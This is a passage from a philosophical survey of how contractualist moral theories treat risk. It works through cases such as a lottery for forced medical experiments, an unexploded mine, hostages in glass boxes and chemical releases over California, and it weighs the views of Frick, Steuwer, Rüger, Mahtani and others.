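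In the case of the town with the treated water, the ex post contractualist answers a similar jump by saying that the larger policy is a different act. That answer is harder to give here. If the country had no aviation authority, nobody would ever take the decision that the theory forbids, yet the same planes would take off and kill the same people. The reply therefore defends the Sunday drive, the single flight and perhaps the building of one small bridge, because in each case probably nobody will die, but it does not defend a government's permitting motoring or aviation year after year.

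Suikkanen's proposal to count the risk a person ran as well as the harm she suffered works less well for aircraft than for vaccines. In the vaccine case, a point of risk had to count for a little over three points of actual harm. Under a flight ban, the traveller with most to lose is certain to lose one point, so at that weight her total complaint is about 1 + 3 = 4. Someone killed on the ground has lost 10 and ran almost no risk, so her complaint is about 10. The weight would have to exceed 9 for the view to permit flying, and 99 if the traveller would lose only a tenth of a point. At such weights, actual deaths would hardly matter, and the view would hardly be ex post.

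### The lives a ban would cost

An ex post contractualist can also question whether a ban would do as little harm as critics assume. Aircraft carry patients and transplant organs. A woman on a remote island who will die tonight unless a plane reaches her has a complaint of 10 against grounding it, and her identity is already known. Someone killed by a falling aircraft years from now has no stronger complaint than hers.

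When complaints are equal, numbers can matter even if we don't add up trivial benefits, and Scanlon has a new explanation of why. He thinks it was a mistake to test a person's reason for rejecting a principle against only the single strongest reason on the other side. In the case of the two rocks, the lone swimmer has to take everyone else's reasons into account, and for her they add up, just as two family members' requests can together give a father sufficient reason to go home early. Her reason to be saved balances that of one person on the other rock, and the reasons of the remaining people make it unreasonable for her to reject a principle of saving the larger group. So if air ambulances save more people than they kill on the ground, the ex post contractualist can permit them.

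Holiday flights are different, because a government could ban them and still allow air ambulances. A defender might point out that some holidaymakers would drive instead and kill pedestrians. If the flights had been killing two people on the ground each year and the extra traffic killed three pedestrians, the ban would cause more deaths than it prevented. But the ex post contractualist would then have a reason to ban long holiday drives as well. The reply protects an activity only when every way of stopping it would lead to deaths. That covers food deliveries, power supplies and the building of hospitals, but probably not tourism, fireworks or a bridge that shortens the journey to the beach.

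One could go further and argue that a country without tourism would be poorer, and that poverty causes deaths. The ex post contractualist can count these deaths, since she already counts victims nobody can name. But her verdict on holidays would then depend on how national income affects mortality, and a small change in the estimate of that effect could reverse it. This also seems to be the wrong reason for permitting holidays, since most people think it is permissible to fly to the seaside whether or not tourism saves lives.

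### Fried's stronger conclusion

Fried doubts that either kind of contractualist can deal with risk. She argues that one person's freedom to act conflicts irreducibly with another's freedom from expected harm, and that any workable rule must let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. In her view, contractualist principles either are aggregation under another name or apply only to "oddball cases at the margins of social life". She points out that in the standard rescue stories the victims are identifiable, the consequences are certain and happen nearby, and the rescue looks undemanding because nobody asks what a general practice of such rescues would require. She suspects that people who think they have found a moral principle are responding to these features, perhaps emotionally.

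In a later chapter, *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, Fried extends the criticism to the ex ante view. She grants that judging by expected outcomes removes what she regards as the paradox in Scanlon's original version, namely that an act's wrongness depends on its consequences. But she thinks the revised theory still works only for a small set of stylised cases.

One could dispute how marginal cases with known victims are. Hospitals decide every day which of two known patients gets the only free bed, and a factory manager faces such a case on learning that a particular machine is unsafe for its operator. This helps contractualists only a little, because Fried's target is the far larger number of cases in driving, building and manufacturing where nobody can name the victim.

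Scanlon's concession about numbers does not settle the matter either. He says he has no general explanation of how several people's reasons combine to defeat one person's. His account of the rocks depends on everyone having the same kind of reason, to be saved from death. Millions of travellers who want a convenient journey do not have that kind of reason against the person on the ground.

The ex ante contractualist has a more direct answer. In the imagined country, one traveller's complaint against a ban outweighs any resident's complaint against flying, so flying can be permissible even if the numbers do not count. Fried will reply that a cost-benefit analyst would have reached the same verdict. But she sets aside whether contractualists have a different rationale for it, and says she does not think the difference unimportant. The rationale is most of what matters to someone who wants to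 be able to justify a policy to each person it affects.

Her objection has more force where the benefit to each person is tiny, as it is in much of ordinary commerce. Suppose a lorry brings two hundred customers their parcels a day early, which is worth a millionth of a point to each, and gives a child on the route a 1 in 5 million chance of being killed. The child's complaint is 0.000002, twice that of any customer. An ex ante contractualist who judged this trip alone would therefore forbid it, although the customers together gain a hundred times what the child can expect to lose.

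The contractualist can answer by judging the general permission for deliveries instead of the single trip. The child's family gets parcels too, and over a lifetime she will probably gain far more from living in a place with deliveries than she loses from the risk. But some people bear the risk and have no use for the benefit. Fried mentions that the literature calls this the "Amish problem", presumably after the religious communities in North America that avoid much modern technology. An Amish child on the same road gains nothing from the parcels. The contractualist can still tell her parents that an ordinary customer would lose more by living without deliveries than their daughter loses from the risk, as long as she doesn't bear a large share of the danger.

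## Forced medical experiments by lottery: rules that favour everyone beforehand

Judging by prospects seems to permit things that nearly everyone would forbid. In 1998 Scanlon worried about one such case, a rule under which the state picks a few people at random and forces them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Suikkanen calls this the Problem of Ex Ante Rules. Adopting such a rule is in everyone's interest beforehand, but it goes on to benefit some people and greatly burden others.

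In an invented example, a country of ten million people faces an infection that will eventually paralyse one of each resident's legs. As before, full health rates 10, life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Researchers can find a cure only through experiments that kill a hundred subjects. Nobody volunteers, so parliament considers choosing them by lottery. Each resident would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being selected and would otherwise enjoy full health. The expected rating would be 0.99999 × 10 = 9.9999 with the lottery, against a certain 8 without it. For comparison, Steuwer quotes lifetime odds of a little over 1 in 180,000 for an American being struck by lightning.

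These payoffs are almost the same as those of Vaccine 1 and Vaccine 2, except that Vaccine 2 was a hundred times more dangerous than the lottery. The ex ante Pareto principle therefore requires the lottery. If parliament leaves the infection alone, it cannot truthfully tell any resident that it acted in her interest. Frick made the same objection to Vaccine 1.

The ex post contractualist forbids the lottery because a conscript loses 8 points for the sake of people who each gain 2, but she forbids Vaccine 2 for the same reason. Suikkanen's compromise, which counts risks as well as harms, doesn't separate the two cases either. If it gives risk enough weight to favour Vaccine 2, it also favours the lottery, because the harms are the same and the risk of death is smaller. Suikkanen could also object that conscripts lose control over their own bodies, since he keeps all the grounds for complaint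 on Scanlon's list and this is one of them. But then that objection, rather than his compromise, would separate the cases, and an ex ante contractualist could use it too.

### Testing a policy one step at a time

Frick's own answer is the decomposition test, which applies to policies that people carry out through a series of voluntary acts. Under this test, such a policy is permissible only if, at each stage, those carrying it out can justify what they are then doing to each person.

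The lottery has four steps. Parliament passes the rule, a computer draws the names, officers fetch the people drawn, and doctors experiment on them. Judged separately, the first two steps can be justified to everyone. But suppose the computer picks Leah. When the officers reach her door, her prospect is 0 if they go on and 8 if they stop, so her complaint against going on is 8. Everyone who escaped the draw has a complaint of 2 against stopping. Leah's complaint is stronger, so the officers must leave her alone, and the same would hold for anyone else drawn. Since nobody may take the last two steps, parliament has no justification for passing the rule.

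Vaccine 2 also involves several steps, from the decision to use it to its manufacture and injection. But when the nurse injects the children, nothing yet distinguishes those the vaccine will fail to protect, and once the virus strikes, no one has any decisions left to make.

| | Forced experiments | Vaccine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prospects when the authorities adopt the policy | 9.9999 for every resident | 9.99 for every child |
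| Prospects when somebody performs the last act | 0 for each conscript, 10 for everyone else | 9.99 for every child |
| Deaths | 100 among ten million | about 1,000 among one million |

The verdicts differ because officials learn the conscripts' names while they can still spare them, whereas nobody learns which children are unlucky until it is too late to help. The difference does not depend on the size of the risk or the number of deaths, both of which are greater for the vaccine. If a blood test showed which children Vaccine 2 would not protect while the authorities could still switch to Vaccine 1, Vaccine 2 would fail the same test as the experiments.

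According to Suikkanen, two other contractualists, Lenman and Rahul Kumar, respond to the problem similarly. Kumar's general approach to risk suits the test well. Rüger quotes him as saying that contractualists look for the principle that is most acceptable to the person who finds it least acceptable. In the lottery, nobody is worse placed than anyone else until the draw, which leaves Leah worse placed than the people who were not chosen. Suikkanen adds that Kumar treats a probability as a frequency in a group, so people have a baseline risk as members of the general population and may have further risks as members of narrower groups. On that measure, Leah's risk is 1 in 100,000 while she belongs only to the general population, and it becomes a certainty when she joins the conscripts, all of whom die.

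### What the test gives up

An ex post contractualist may suspect that Frick has borrowed her reasoning. Parliament rejects the lottery because it knows that somebody will end up with a complaint of 8, although it can't yet say who, and Reibetanz argued in much the same way about unknown victims. But Frick can reply that he never counts an unidentified victim's complaint against passing the rule. Leah's complaint counts against fetching her, when she has been identified and faces certain death, and parliament refuses only because it shouldn't set up a scheme that nobody may carry out. The vaccine case shows that this difference is real, because everyone there also knows that some child will almost certainly die, and Frick still permits the vaccine.

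A contractualist who gives this reply must abandon the ex ante Pareto principle, at least as a guide to whole policies. The lottery gave every resident a prospect worth 9.9999, and applying the test leaves them all with 8. The contractualist can keep the principle for single acts, or limit it to policies made up entirely of permissible acts. Either way, he can no longer argue that a policy is unjustifiable simply because it is worse for everyone beforehand, which was the most persuasive part of the case for Vaccine 2.

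Judging by prospects also favours the experiments before the draw and rules them out afterwards, whichever hundred names come up. This conflicts with the sure-thing principle, which holds roughly that if you would reject an option whatever you were about to learn, you should reject it now. Frick's requirement that every step pass at least prevents this reversal from wasting resources. Suppose running the draw takes 0.01 points from each resident. Officials who judged each step without thinking about the next would pass the rule, run the draw and then release all the conscripts, leaving everyone at 7.99 instead of 8.

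Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, finds a similar fault in another ex ante theory. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and the ex ante version applies this to people's expectations rather than to their outcomes. Gustafsson argues that this version recommends sequences of choices that worsen everyone's expectations, even though it seems to have the advantage of never recommending a single choice that does. The decomposition test also recommends such a sequence, one that gives every resident 8 when another would have given them 9.9999.

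Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, discusses limited aggregation, the view that enough cases of paralysis might outweigh one death but no number of migraines could. According to Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, Horton argues that views of this kind give unacceptable verdicts in cases with risk and multiple decisions. His argument isn't about forced experiments, and it doesn't directly target ex ante contractualists who reject all aggregation. But these contractualists also compare complaints afresh at each step, and the lottery shows that they too run into trouble over a series of choices.

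Wu's defence of limited aggregation may help Frick. Wu argues that risk is not the source of Horton's problem, because exactly similar arguments work without it. He thinks the conflict is with certain principles of diachronic choice, which govern how choices made at different times must fit together, and that we should give these principles up. One of his reasons is that they clash with intuitions about parity, where neither of two options is better than the other and yet they aren't exactly equal. For example, a woman might leave a teaching job for a career in music that is on a par with it, and later leave music for a slightly worse teaching job. Each move was reasonable, yet she ends up with a worse job than she started with. A defender of Frick could similarly say that Leah acquires a new objection on the day of the draw, and that the officers are not being inconsistent when they respond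 to it by leaving her alone. That seems a fair defence of the officers, although ten million people will then lose the use of a leg.

### When no step follows the draw

The decomposition test can stop the experiments only if somebody still has to act after the draw. The government could avoid that step. It might release an agent into the reservoirs that kills a hundred people at random, while sensors in every home record the data the researchers need. Everyone's prospects are the same as before. The last act is opening a valve, and at that moment every resident still has a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of full health. This scheme passes the test, but most people who object to fetching Leah will object to it too. It would be strange if merging two steps into one removed the objection.

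Officials could also keep the steps separate and make sure that they never learn the names. Steuwer retells a story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it, about an Allied air base in the South Pacific during the Second World War, where a pilot had only a 1 in 4 chance of surviving his missions. Under a proposed scheme, half of the pilots, chosen by lot, would fly with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the rest would not have to fly. This would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival to 1 in 2. The base rejected the scheme. Under the decomposition test, a reason to reject it is that, once the lots were drawn, the commanders would be sending particular men to certain death.

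Nir Eyal has suggested a different explanation, that the commanders rather than the enemy would be killing the pilots. Steuwer doubts this. He says he would react the same way if sabotage had left some planes short of fuel and the commanders merely declined to call them back.

Steuwer changes the story so that every pilot takes off, and neither the pilots nor the commanders know which planes carry bombs. The pilots of the empty planes have orders to land at another base once they find out. Frick takes probabilities to measure people's ignorance, so on his view each pilot still has a 1 in 2 chance at take-off and the order may be permissible. Steuwer finds it no less objectionable than the original scheme. He therefore applies the test to objective chances. Once the planes are loaded, half of the pilots are doomed, whether or not anybody knows which half. This rules out schemes with sealed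 names. It would not rule out the reservoir scheme, though, if the agent really strikes by chance and no one's fate is fixed when the valve opens.

### Whether the wrong is using people

A simpler explanation is that the experiments use people. The researchers need the conscripts to suffer to learn anything, while Vaccine 2 would work just as well if no child died. The reservoir scheme resembles the case of the town that treated its water to cure sore joints. In both cases officials add something to the water without consent, a few people die at random, and everyone's prospects improve. In the town the death is a side effect of the cure, whereas the government obtains its cure through the deaths in the reservoir scheme. If the reservoir scheme is much worse, neither the odds nor the number of steps can be the reason.

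Other changes to the lottery support this explanation. If the experiments left conscripts with a life rated 6.5 instead of killing them, Leah's complaint against the officers would be 1.5. Everyone else's would still be 2, so the decomposition test would let the officers drag her away. If instead the infection were about to kill five patients in a known hospital ward, and a fatal experiment on Leah would save them, her complaint and theirs would be equally strong. Contractualists who let numbers break ties would then have to side with the five. Hardly anyone would accept that, just as hardly anyone thinks a surgeon may cut up a healthy visitor to supply five patients with organs.

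Frick has a further reason to want this explanation. He lets other moral principles overrule contractualism when the numbers are large enough, and ten million paralysed legs against a hundred lives may well be large enough. Without a special objection to using people, that exception could permit the experiments. Steuwer suggests that the complaint against being used as a mere means is, if anything, stronger than the complaint against not being saved. But he notes that most philosophers who believe in rights against being used this way think those rights can give way to avert a moral catastrophe. In *The Morality of Risks in Research*, a response to a paper by Kumar, Kamm (2016) too discusses uncertainty separately from treating someone as a mere means.

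The ex ante contractualist can count this objection without changing his method. A rule that puts everyone's body at the state's disposal affects every resident from the day parliament passes it, so the complaint need not be discounted for improbability. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give it. Each resident stands to gain almost 2 points from the lottery, as much as the use of a leg is worth, and 99,999 in 100,000 of them will never need the protection they give up. If complaints were only about well-being, it would be hard to believe that the protection is worth that much. Scanlon thinks complaints can be about other things too, but he gives no scale for weighing control over one's body against the use of a leg.

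If using people were the whole explanation, the decomposition test would be unnecessary. We can check this with a lottery that uses nobody. Suppose the authorities have enough of Vaccine 1 for all of Frick's million children and enough of a perfect vaccine for 999,000, but time to distribute only one of the two vaccines. If they drew lots for the perfect vaccine, the 1,000 losers would die of the virus, and their deaths would serve no purpose. Each child's prospect before the draw is 9.99, the same as with Vaccine 2. The test forbids handing out the perfect vaccine after the draw, because each loser would have lived with Vaccine 1. Anyone who finds this lottery as acceptable as Vaccine 2 should conclude that the test is too strict, while anyone who finds it worse has a reason to keep the test. Intuitions are probably less firm here than about Leah.

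Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, thinks risk should not be modelled the same way in every case. He would judge by prospects where everyone's claims align at the time the agent has to act. In his account, they align because people whose claims might later conflict have a duty to waive them for the sake of others. Unless the children who lose the draw have such a duty, their claims conflict with other people's by the time the nurses arrive. His condition may also explain the reservoir scheme, which the decomposition test could not explain. It is fairly plausible that a person must accept her share of the risk from a vaccine that everybody needs, but much less plausible that she must let researchers kill her for a cure, even if her chance of being picked is 1 in 100,000.

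## The unexploded mine: whether it matters that the victim is not yet known

Frick's decomposition test protects Leah because the officers know who she is by the time they reach her door. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau had argued in 1998 that a victim's complaint should count in full even before anyone knows who the victim is. Her example, which Suikkanen quotes, is set in a village just after a war. One mine lies somewhere in a field that a hundred labourers are about to till. One of them is certain to strike it, and they will work so far apart that it can injure only that person. You have a device that finds and removes mines safely, and only you can operate it. But you are weak and the weather is bad, so you will catch pneumonia if you go out. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

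If the pneumonia counts as 1, the injury counts as 10. Judged by prospects, each labourer has a complaint of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 against your staying in bed, which is a tenth of your complaint against going out, so you may stay in bed. This result depends on the number of labourers in the field. With nine, each has a complaint of about 1.1 and you must go. With eleven, each has a complaint of about 0.9 and you need not, although in both cases one person will suffer the same injury if you stay in bed. A utilitarian would require you to go in every version.

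Reibetanz Moreau would too. Suppose you knew that the labourer who will strike the mine is Marta. Her complaint of 10 would outweigh yours. You already know just as much about the injury, except whose it will be. Learning Marta's name would not strengthen the complaint, so the complaint is just as strong without it. Suikkanen calls this the Argument from Irrelevant Information.

Frick would reply, as he did about the vaccines, that the full complaint belongs to nobody in particular. Whether this reply fits the mine depends on when the labourers are assigned their strips, which the story leaves out. If the foreman has already given each labourer a strip to till, you could identify the victim from a map of the field and a list of who has which strip. In that case there is already a particular victim, though you don't know who it is, and Reibetanz Moreau's argument seems right. If the labourers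 will draw lots for the strips tomorrow morning, you could not identify the victim today even with a map and a list, because nobody is the victim yet. In that case the argument assumes the point in dispute, that a complaint can count before anyone in particular has it.

### Deciding as if you knew everything

Another argument for Reibetanz Moreau's conclusion does not begin with complaints. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) presents a case in which two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger called Teresa helps them. She can produce only one of two medicines and must give the same one to both. The equal medicine leaves both children with a considerable visual impairment, rated 0.8, where full sight is 1. The risky medicine leaves one child with full sight and the other with a severe impairment, rated 0.65, and each child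 has an even chance of getting full sight.

The risky medicine gives each child an expected 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825, compared with 0.8 from the equal medicine, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. But if Teresa knew that Adam would be the lucky one, her options would be 1 for Adam and 0.65 for Bill, or 0.8 for each. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should then choose the equal medicine, because it matters more to help the child who would end up worse off. The same would be true if she knew that Bill would be the lucky one. She can work this out in advance, so she already knows what she would choose with full information, and they think it would be irrational to choose anything else. They call this the Principle of Full Information.

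They also use the principle to answer Frick's claim that a good bet is justifiable to each child because it was in that child's interest. Teresa might say that a guardian who cared only about Bill would have asked for the risky medicine, but he would have done so only because he did not know how it would turn out. If Teresa could have learned the outcome without any sacrifice and didn't, she could hardly defend herself to Bill by citing his guardian's ignorance. When she cannot learn the outcome, she can still infer that the two children's guardians would disagree if they were fully informed, and that she would side with the one whose child was going to lose.

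The principle does not apply to choices in which the answer depends on what one would learn. If Adam were the only patient, full information might support giving him either medicine. The same is true if both children are certain to have the same outcome. This gives ex post contractualists a good answer to Frick's complaint that they treat Clara, the single patient in his example, differently from one child among a million. Full information would show in some cases that Clara should take Vaccine 2 and in others that she should not, so she has to go by the odds.

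For the same reason, though, the principle covers fewer cases than one might expect. It applies only when one ranking is right in every possible state of the world. With Frick's independent risks, it is possible that no child dies, and then Vaccine 2 is better for everyone. That outcome is extremely unlikely, but in the town with the treated water the chance that nobody dies is 37 per cent, so the principle clearly does not apply there. It does apply to the mine, because one labourer is certain to be hurt, and it implies that you should go out.

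An ex ante contractualist can also question how the argument describes the outcomes. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that a loss may be less unfair to a child who had an equal chance of winning. If so, they say, Teresa should count that chance as part of the outcome, and it might then be rational for her to choose the risky medicine. The ex ante contractualist can add that losing a bet that was in your interest is a different outcome from losing when nobody considered your interest. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would presumably answer that a bet that looked good only because of ignorance is worth little to the child who lost it. This is the same disagreement the argument began with, so the principle of rationality does not settle it.

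Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's real example is a 2009 decision by the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force to recommend against routine mammograms for women in their forties. For each woman, the expected harms, mainly from false alarms and follow-up tests, slightly outweighed the expected benefits, but screening would have greatly helped the few with undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for one patient should not advise a test that is expected to do that patient more harm than good. But they think public officials also have a duty to those who end up worst off, and might move money from services that modestly benefit every woman to make screening less burdensome.

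### Two names for the same patient

The ex ante view also assumes that each person has one definite prospect. Anna Mahtani denies this in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*. In her example, a doctor, Penelope, is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of a medicine that both need. Reception tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones is running late. Penelope knows these are her two patients, but not which is which. A full dose is worth 10 to either woman and half a dose is worth 4.

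| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose to whoever came first | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Penelope identifies the patients by their first names, both have better prospects when the first to arrive gets the full dose, but if she identifies them by their surnames, one has much worse prospects. The two women and Penelope's evidence are the same in both calculations.

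Mahtani argues that almost any uncertainty will produce this result. Suppose a coin has rolled under the sofa, and a policy gives 10 units of welfare to Chris if it landed heads and to Dom if it landed tails. Chris and Dom each have a prospect of 5, but "the person the coin favours" has a prospect of 10 and "the person it doesn't favour" has a prospect of 0. Insisting on ordinary names doesn't help, because choosing which descriptions matter is itself a moral choice, and the ex ante Pareto principle was attractive because it seemed to require no such choice.

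She considers two ways of repairing the principle. One counts a policy as better for everyone if it is better under at least one way of describing the people affected, and she argues that this amounts to a version of utilitarianism. She prefers the other, which requires the policy to be better under every way of describing them and so makes the principle much weaker. Suppose we may describe Frick's children as "the child who will fare worst with Vaccine 2", "the child who will fare second worst" and so on. The child who will fare worst is almost certain to die with Vaccine 2, so it is not better for everyone under these descriptions, and the principle no longer supports it.

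Frick could object that before the virus strikes, "the child who will fare worst" does not yet refer to anybody. That may be right, but he would then be conceding Mahtani's point that he needs a rule about which descriptions to allow. The rule can't simply be to use people's names, because then a name would matter after all.

### Twenty-six hostages in glass boxes

Rüger tests whether knowing the victims' identities matters by varying Frick's third vaccine. Suppose there are two vaccines, each certain to fail a different thousand children because of their genes. A computer failure has destroyed the test results, so nobody knows who these children are. The vaccines are equally good, and the authorities pick one at random. Before they use it, they recover its test results and learn which thousand children it will fail.

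An ex ante contractualist apparently has to switch vaccines, because an identified child now has a complaint of about 10 against the one originally chosen, while each child's complaint against the other is only 0.01. Rüger thinks the switch would be arbitrary. It would amount to a second, unnecessary lottery and would sacrifice a thousand children merely because no one yet knows who they are.

In his other test, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must tell him to fire either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at each of the other 25. The extra-heavy glass will stop the bullets but crack, leaving the occupants permanently disfigured and lowering each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. When you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, her complaint of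 10 outweighs the others' complaints of 0.5, and every contractualist will spare her.

Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so neither you nor the hostages know who is in the ordinary one. If the villain fires at the ordinary box, each hostage can expect 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he fires at the others, each can expect 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. The ex ante contractualist must therefore let him kill the person in the ordinary box, and each hostage would want the same.

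The ex ante contractualist's verdict depends on the number of heavy boxes. With 19 she would spare the person in the ordinary box, and with 21 she would not. Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". Rüger objects that it is the kind of adding up contractualists wanted to avoid, because having more hostages doesn't make any one hostage's scars worse. He has a point, but ex post contractualists should be careful with it, because sensitivity to numbers is a problem for them too. On their view, whether it is permissible to treat the town's water changes between 117 and 118 residents.

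The opaque boxes case is more damaging because someone is already sitting behind the ordinary glass. Jeff McMahan and Tom Sinclair suggested to Rüger that an ex ante contractualist could point out that one hostage is sure to die if the villain fires at the ordinary box, so it isn't true that every hostage has a 1 in 26 chance. Rüger answers that Frick cannot say this, because Frick measures probability by what people know. That answer seems decisive against Frick.

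### Fates already fixed and fates still open

Steuwer thinks an ex ante contractualist should use objective chances instead of probabilities that reflect people's ignorance. He develops this view, which he calls objective ex ante contractualism, through Otsuka's sequence of cases, which includes Wheel and Guns. In the first case, Dust, a government must release a hazard over Florida or California to stop a pathogen. If it chooses Florida, Bob Johnson will lose a leg. If it chooses California, a cloud of dust will kill the one resident out of forty million who has a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that resident is.

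If we go by what people know, each Californian's complaint is 10 ÷ 40,000,000 = 0.00000025. Bob's is about 2, if we rate a lost leg like a paralysed one, so the government should choose California. Steuwer agrees with Otsuka that this is wrong. He calls "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" a rigid designator, a description that picks out the same person however things turn out. That person is certain to die if the government releases the dust, so her complaint is 10, and Bob must lose his leg.

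In Wheel, by contrast, "the Californian whom the ball hits" could be anyone until the wheel spins, so Steuwer, unlike Otsuka, thinks the government may use the wheel. He gives the same verdict in Guns, because no Californian's own chance has changed.

Steuwer defends the distinction by imagining the president explaining herself before the government acts. She could address "Charlotte Williams, resident of Santa Barbara" or "the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever he or she may be". Both messages are meant for the same person, and the name adds nothing that bears on the justification. Contractualists already ask what could be justified to people under ideal conditions, so he sees no reason to assume that the president doesn't know the name. By contrast, a message to whichever Californian the ball will hit has no particular recipient. If Bob loses his leg for that person's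 sake, nobody will ever be able to tell him who it is, because the government will never spin the wheel.

This also gives Steuwer an answer to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve. In Dust, a fully informed guardian would know that his charge carries the gene and would refuse on her behalf, so it matters little that uninformed guardians would agree. In Wheel, a guardian who knew everything about his charge would still think the wheel nearly harmless to her. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's guardians also know how chance events will turn out. But Steuwer argues that if the wheel never spins, there is usually no fact about where the ball would have landed, so there is nothing more for a guardian to know.

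The view handles Rüger's cases well. It is already settled which hostage is behind the ordinary glass and which children have the wrong gene, so their complaints count in full even if no one knows who they are. Steuwer can also explain why Marta's complaint outweighs yours if the foreman has already allotted the strips. But he has to say that you may stay in bed if the labourers will draw lots for the strips tomorrow. It is hard to believe that the timing of the allotment matters so much to what you owe the labourers tonight.

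One of his arguments about Wheel might help. The person hit by the ball would not have been allowed to save herself from so small a risk at the cost of Bob's leg, so she cannot complain that the government, which had no reason to favour her, did not sacrifice his leg for her. Similarly, a labourer facing a 1 per cent chance of injury may not give you pneumonia to escape it, so perhaps she cannot complain if you decline to catch it for her sake. An ex post contractualist will reply that this again assumes that what she may ask for depends on her chances rather than on what happens to her.

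A more general worry is that objective chances may not exist. If physics fixes every event in advance, the wheel's victim is as doomed as the carrier of the gene. Rüger thinks a moral theory should not depend on whether this is so. Steuwer answers that whether an event is a matter of chance depends on the level of description. The facts about coins and people at the scale on which people act leave the next toss open, even if the exact force on the coin would settle it, because nobody can choose to toss a coin with exactly that force. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is fixed and people just don't know it. On this account, road accidents and falling aircraft are matters of chance, so Steuwer can allow driving and flying.

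He contrasts these accidents with lethal allergic reactions, which he does not regard as random in the same sense. In the town with the treated water, then, the council may use the chemical if it kills by a random process in the body, but not if it kills residents who carry a particular gene, even though nobody can test for the gene. Steuwer accepts that the mechanism matters, since in the gene case the council would be dooming someone. But it isn't obvious why a gene should count as part of the world at the scale on which people act when the force on a coin does not. Nobody can see either, and the council can't choose its victims by their genes, just as a gambler can't choose the force of his toss.

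Steuwer's view also applies when more people would die. If the wheel released ten balls and killed ten people, each Californian's risk would still be only 1 in 4 million, and he would still let the government spin it rather than take Bob's leg. He admits that this is hard to accept, but he thinks the opposite judgement leads to circular preferences. Most people would save ten unknown lives rather than Bob's leg. They would save Bob's leg rather than spare everyone in California a two-month limp. Yet they would also let California vaccinate everyone against the limp with a vaccine that kills one person in four million, or ten people in expectation. Steuwer avoids the circle by giving up the first judgement. He adds that with enough victims, other moral considerations could override this verdict, as Frick also allows.

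### One expected death, spread in different ways

An ex post contractualist thinks the victim in Wheel has a full complaint, but must also account for Guns, where there may be no victim. Steuwer proposes that such a contractualist use Ex Post Discounting, the method already illustrated with the town and the aircraft. It discounts the complaints of the worst-off person, the second worst-off, the third and so on in the same way. In Guns, the chances of at least one, two and three deaths are 63, 26 and 8 per cent, so the worst-off Californian has a complaint of 6.3, the second worst-off 2.6 and the third 0.8. In Wheel, the worst-off has a complaint of 10 and everyone else 0.

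Is the wheel worse than the guns, given that both lead to one expected death? Victor Tadros has argued that it can matter how deaths are spread across possible outcomes. In his example, one option is certain to kill exactly one person. The other has a 25 per cent chance of killing nobody, a 50 per cent chance of killing one person and a 25 per cent chance of killing two. Tadros would choose the second, because he thinks we have a special reason to avoid situations in which harm is certain. He also denies that two deaths are twice as hard to justify as one, because nobody suffers a double loss.

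Steuwer objects that this gives less weight to a death when somebody else dies too. Dying is just as bad for the second victim as it would have been if she were the only one. Separate concern for each person seems to require that her death count equally in both cases, so he thinks ex post contractualists should treat Tadros's options alike. His general principle, Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, is that we should judge two policies alike if they have the same expected losses and differ only in how those losses are spread over the possible outcomes.

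He then shows that an ex post contractualist cannot keep this principle together with Ex Post Discounting. In a case he calls Gas, the government can release a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone in California. As in the other cases, the expected number of deaths is one, but the worst-off Californian almost certainly comes to no harm.

| | Chance that anyone dies | Strongest complaint: what people know | Strongest complaint: objective chances | Strongest complaint: Ex Post Discounting |
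|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | certain | 0.00000025 | 10 | 10 |
| Wheel | certain | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 | 10 |
| Guns | 63% | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 | 6.3 |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 |

Under Ex Post Discounting, the worst-off Californian's complaint in Wheel and Guns is stronger than Bob's, which is about 2, so the government must choose Florida. In Gas, the Californian's complaint is far weaker than Bob's, so the government may release the gas. Under Equal Treatment, the government should not release the gas either. The ex post contractualist could reach that verdict by adding up forty million tiny complaints, but the same reasoning would let Scanlon's football fans add up theirs, and Jones would have to stay under the transmitter.

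She might reply that even a minute risk of death differs in kind from missing some football. Steuwer gives the good answer that an ex ante contractualist could say the same. If tiny risks of death together outweigh Bob's leg, they do so in Wheel as well, and we no longer need the ex post view to protect the people in that case.

He also thinks that treating such risks as serious has an absurd result. Suppose we can save only one of two dying people, and saving one of them means calling an ambulance that might run somebody over. If tiny risks of death mattered in their own right, that risk would oblige us to save the other. Steuwer concludes that the ex post contractualist should permit the gas and give up Equal Treatment. The ex post contractualist is then also biased against unknown victims in some cases, which weakens her usual charge against the ex ante view.

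### A revolver or a closed box

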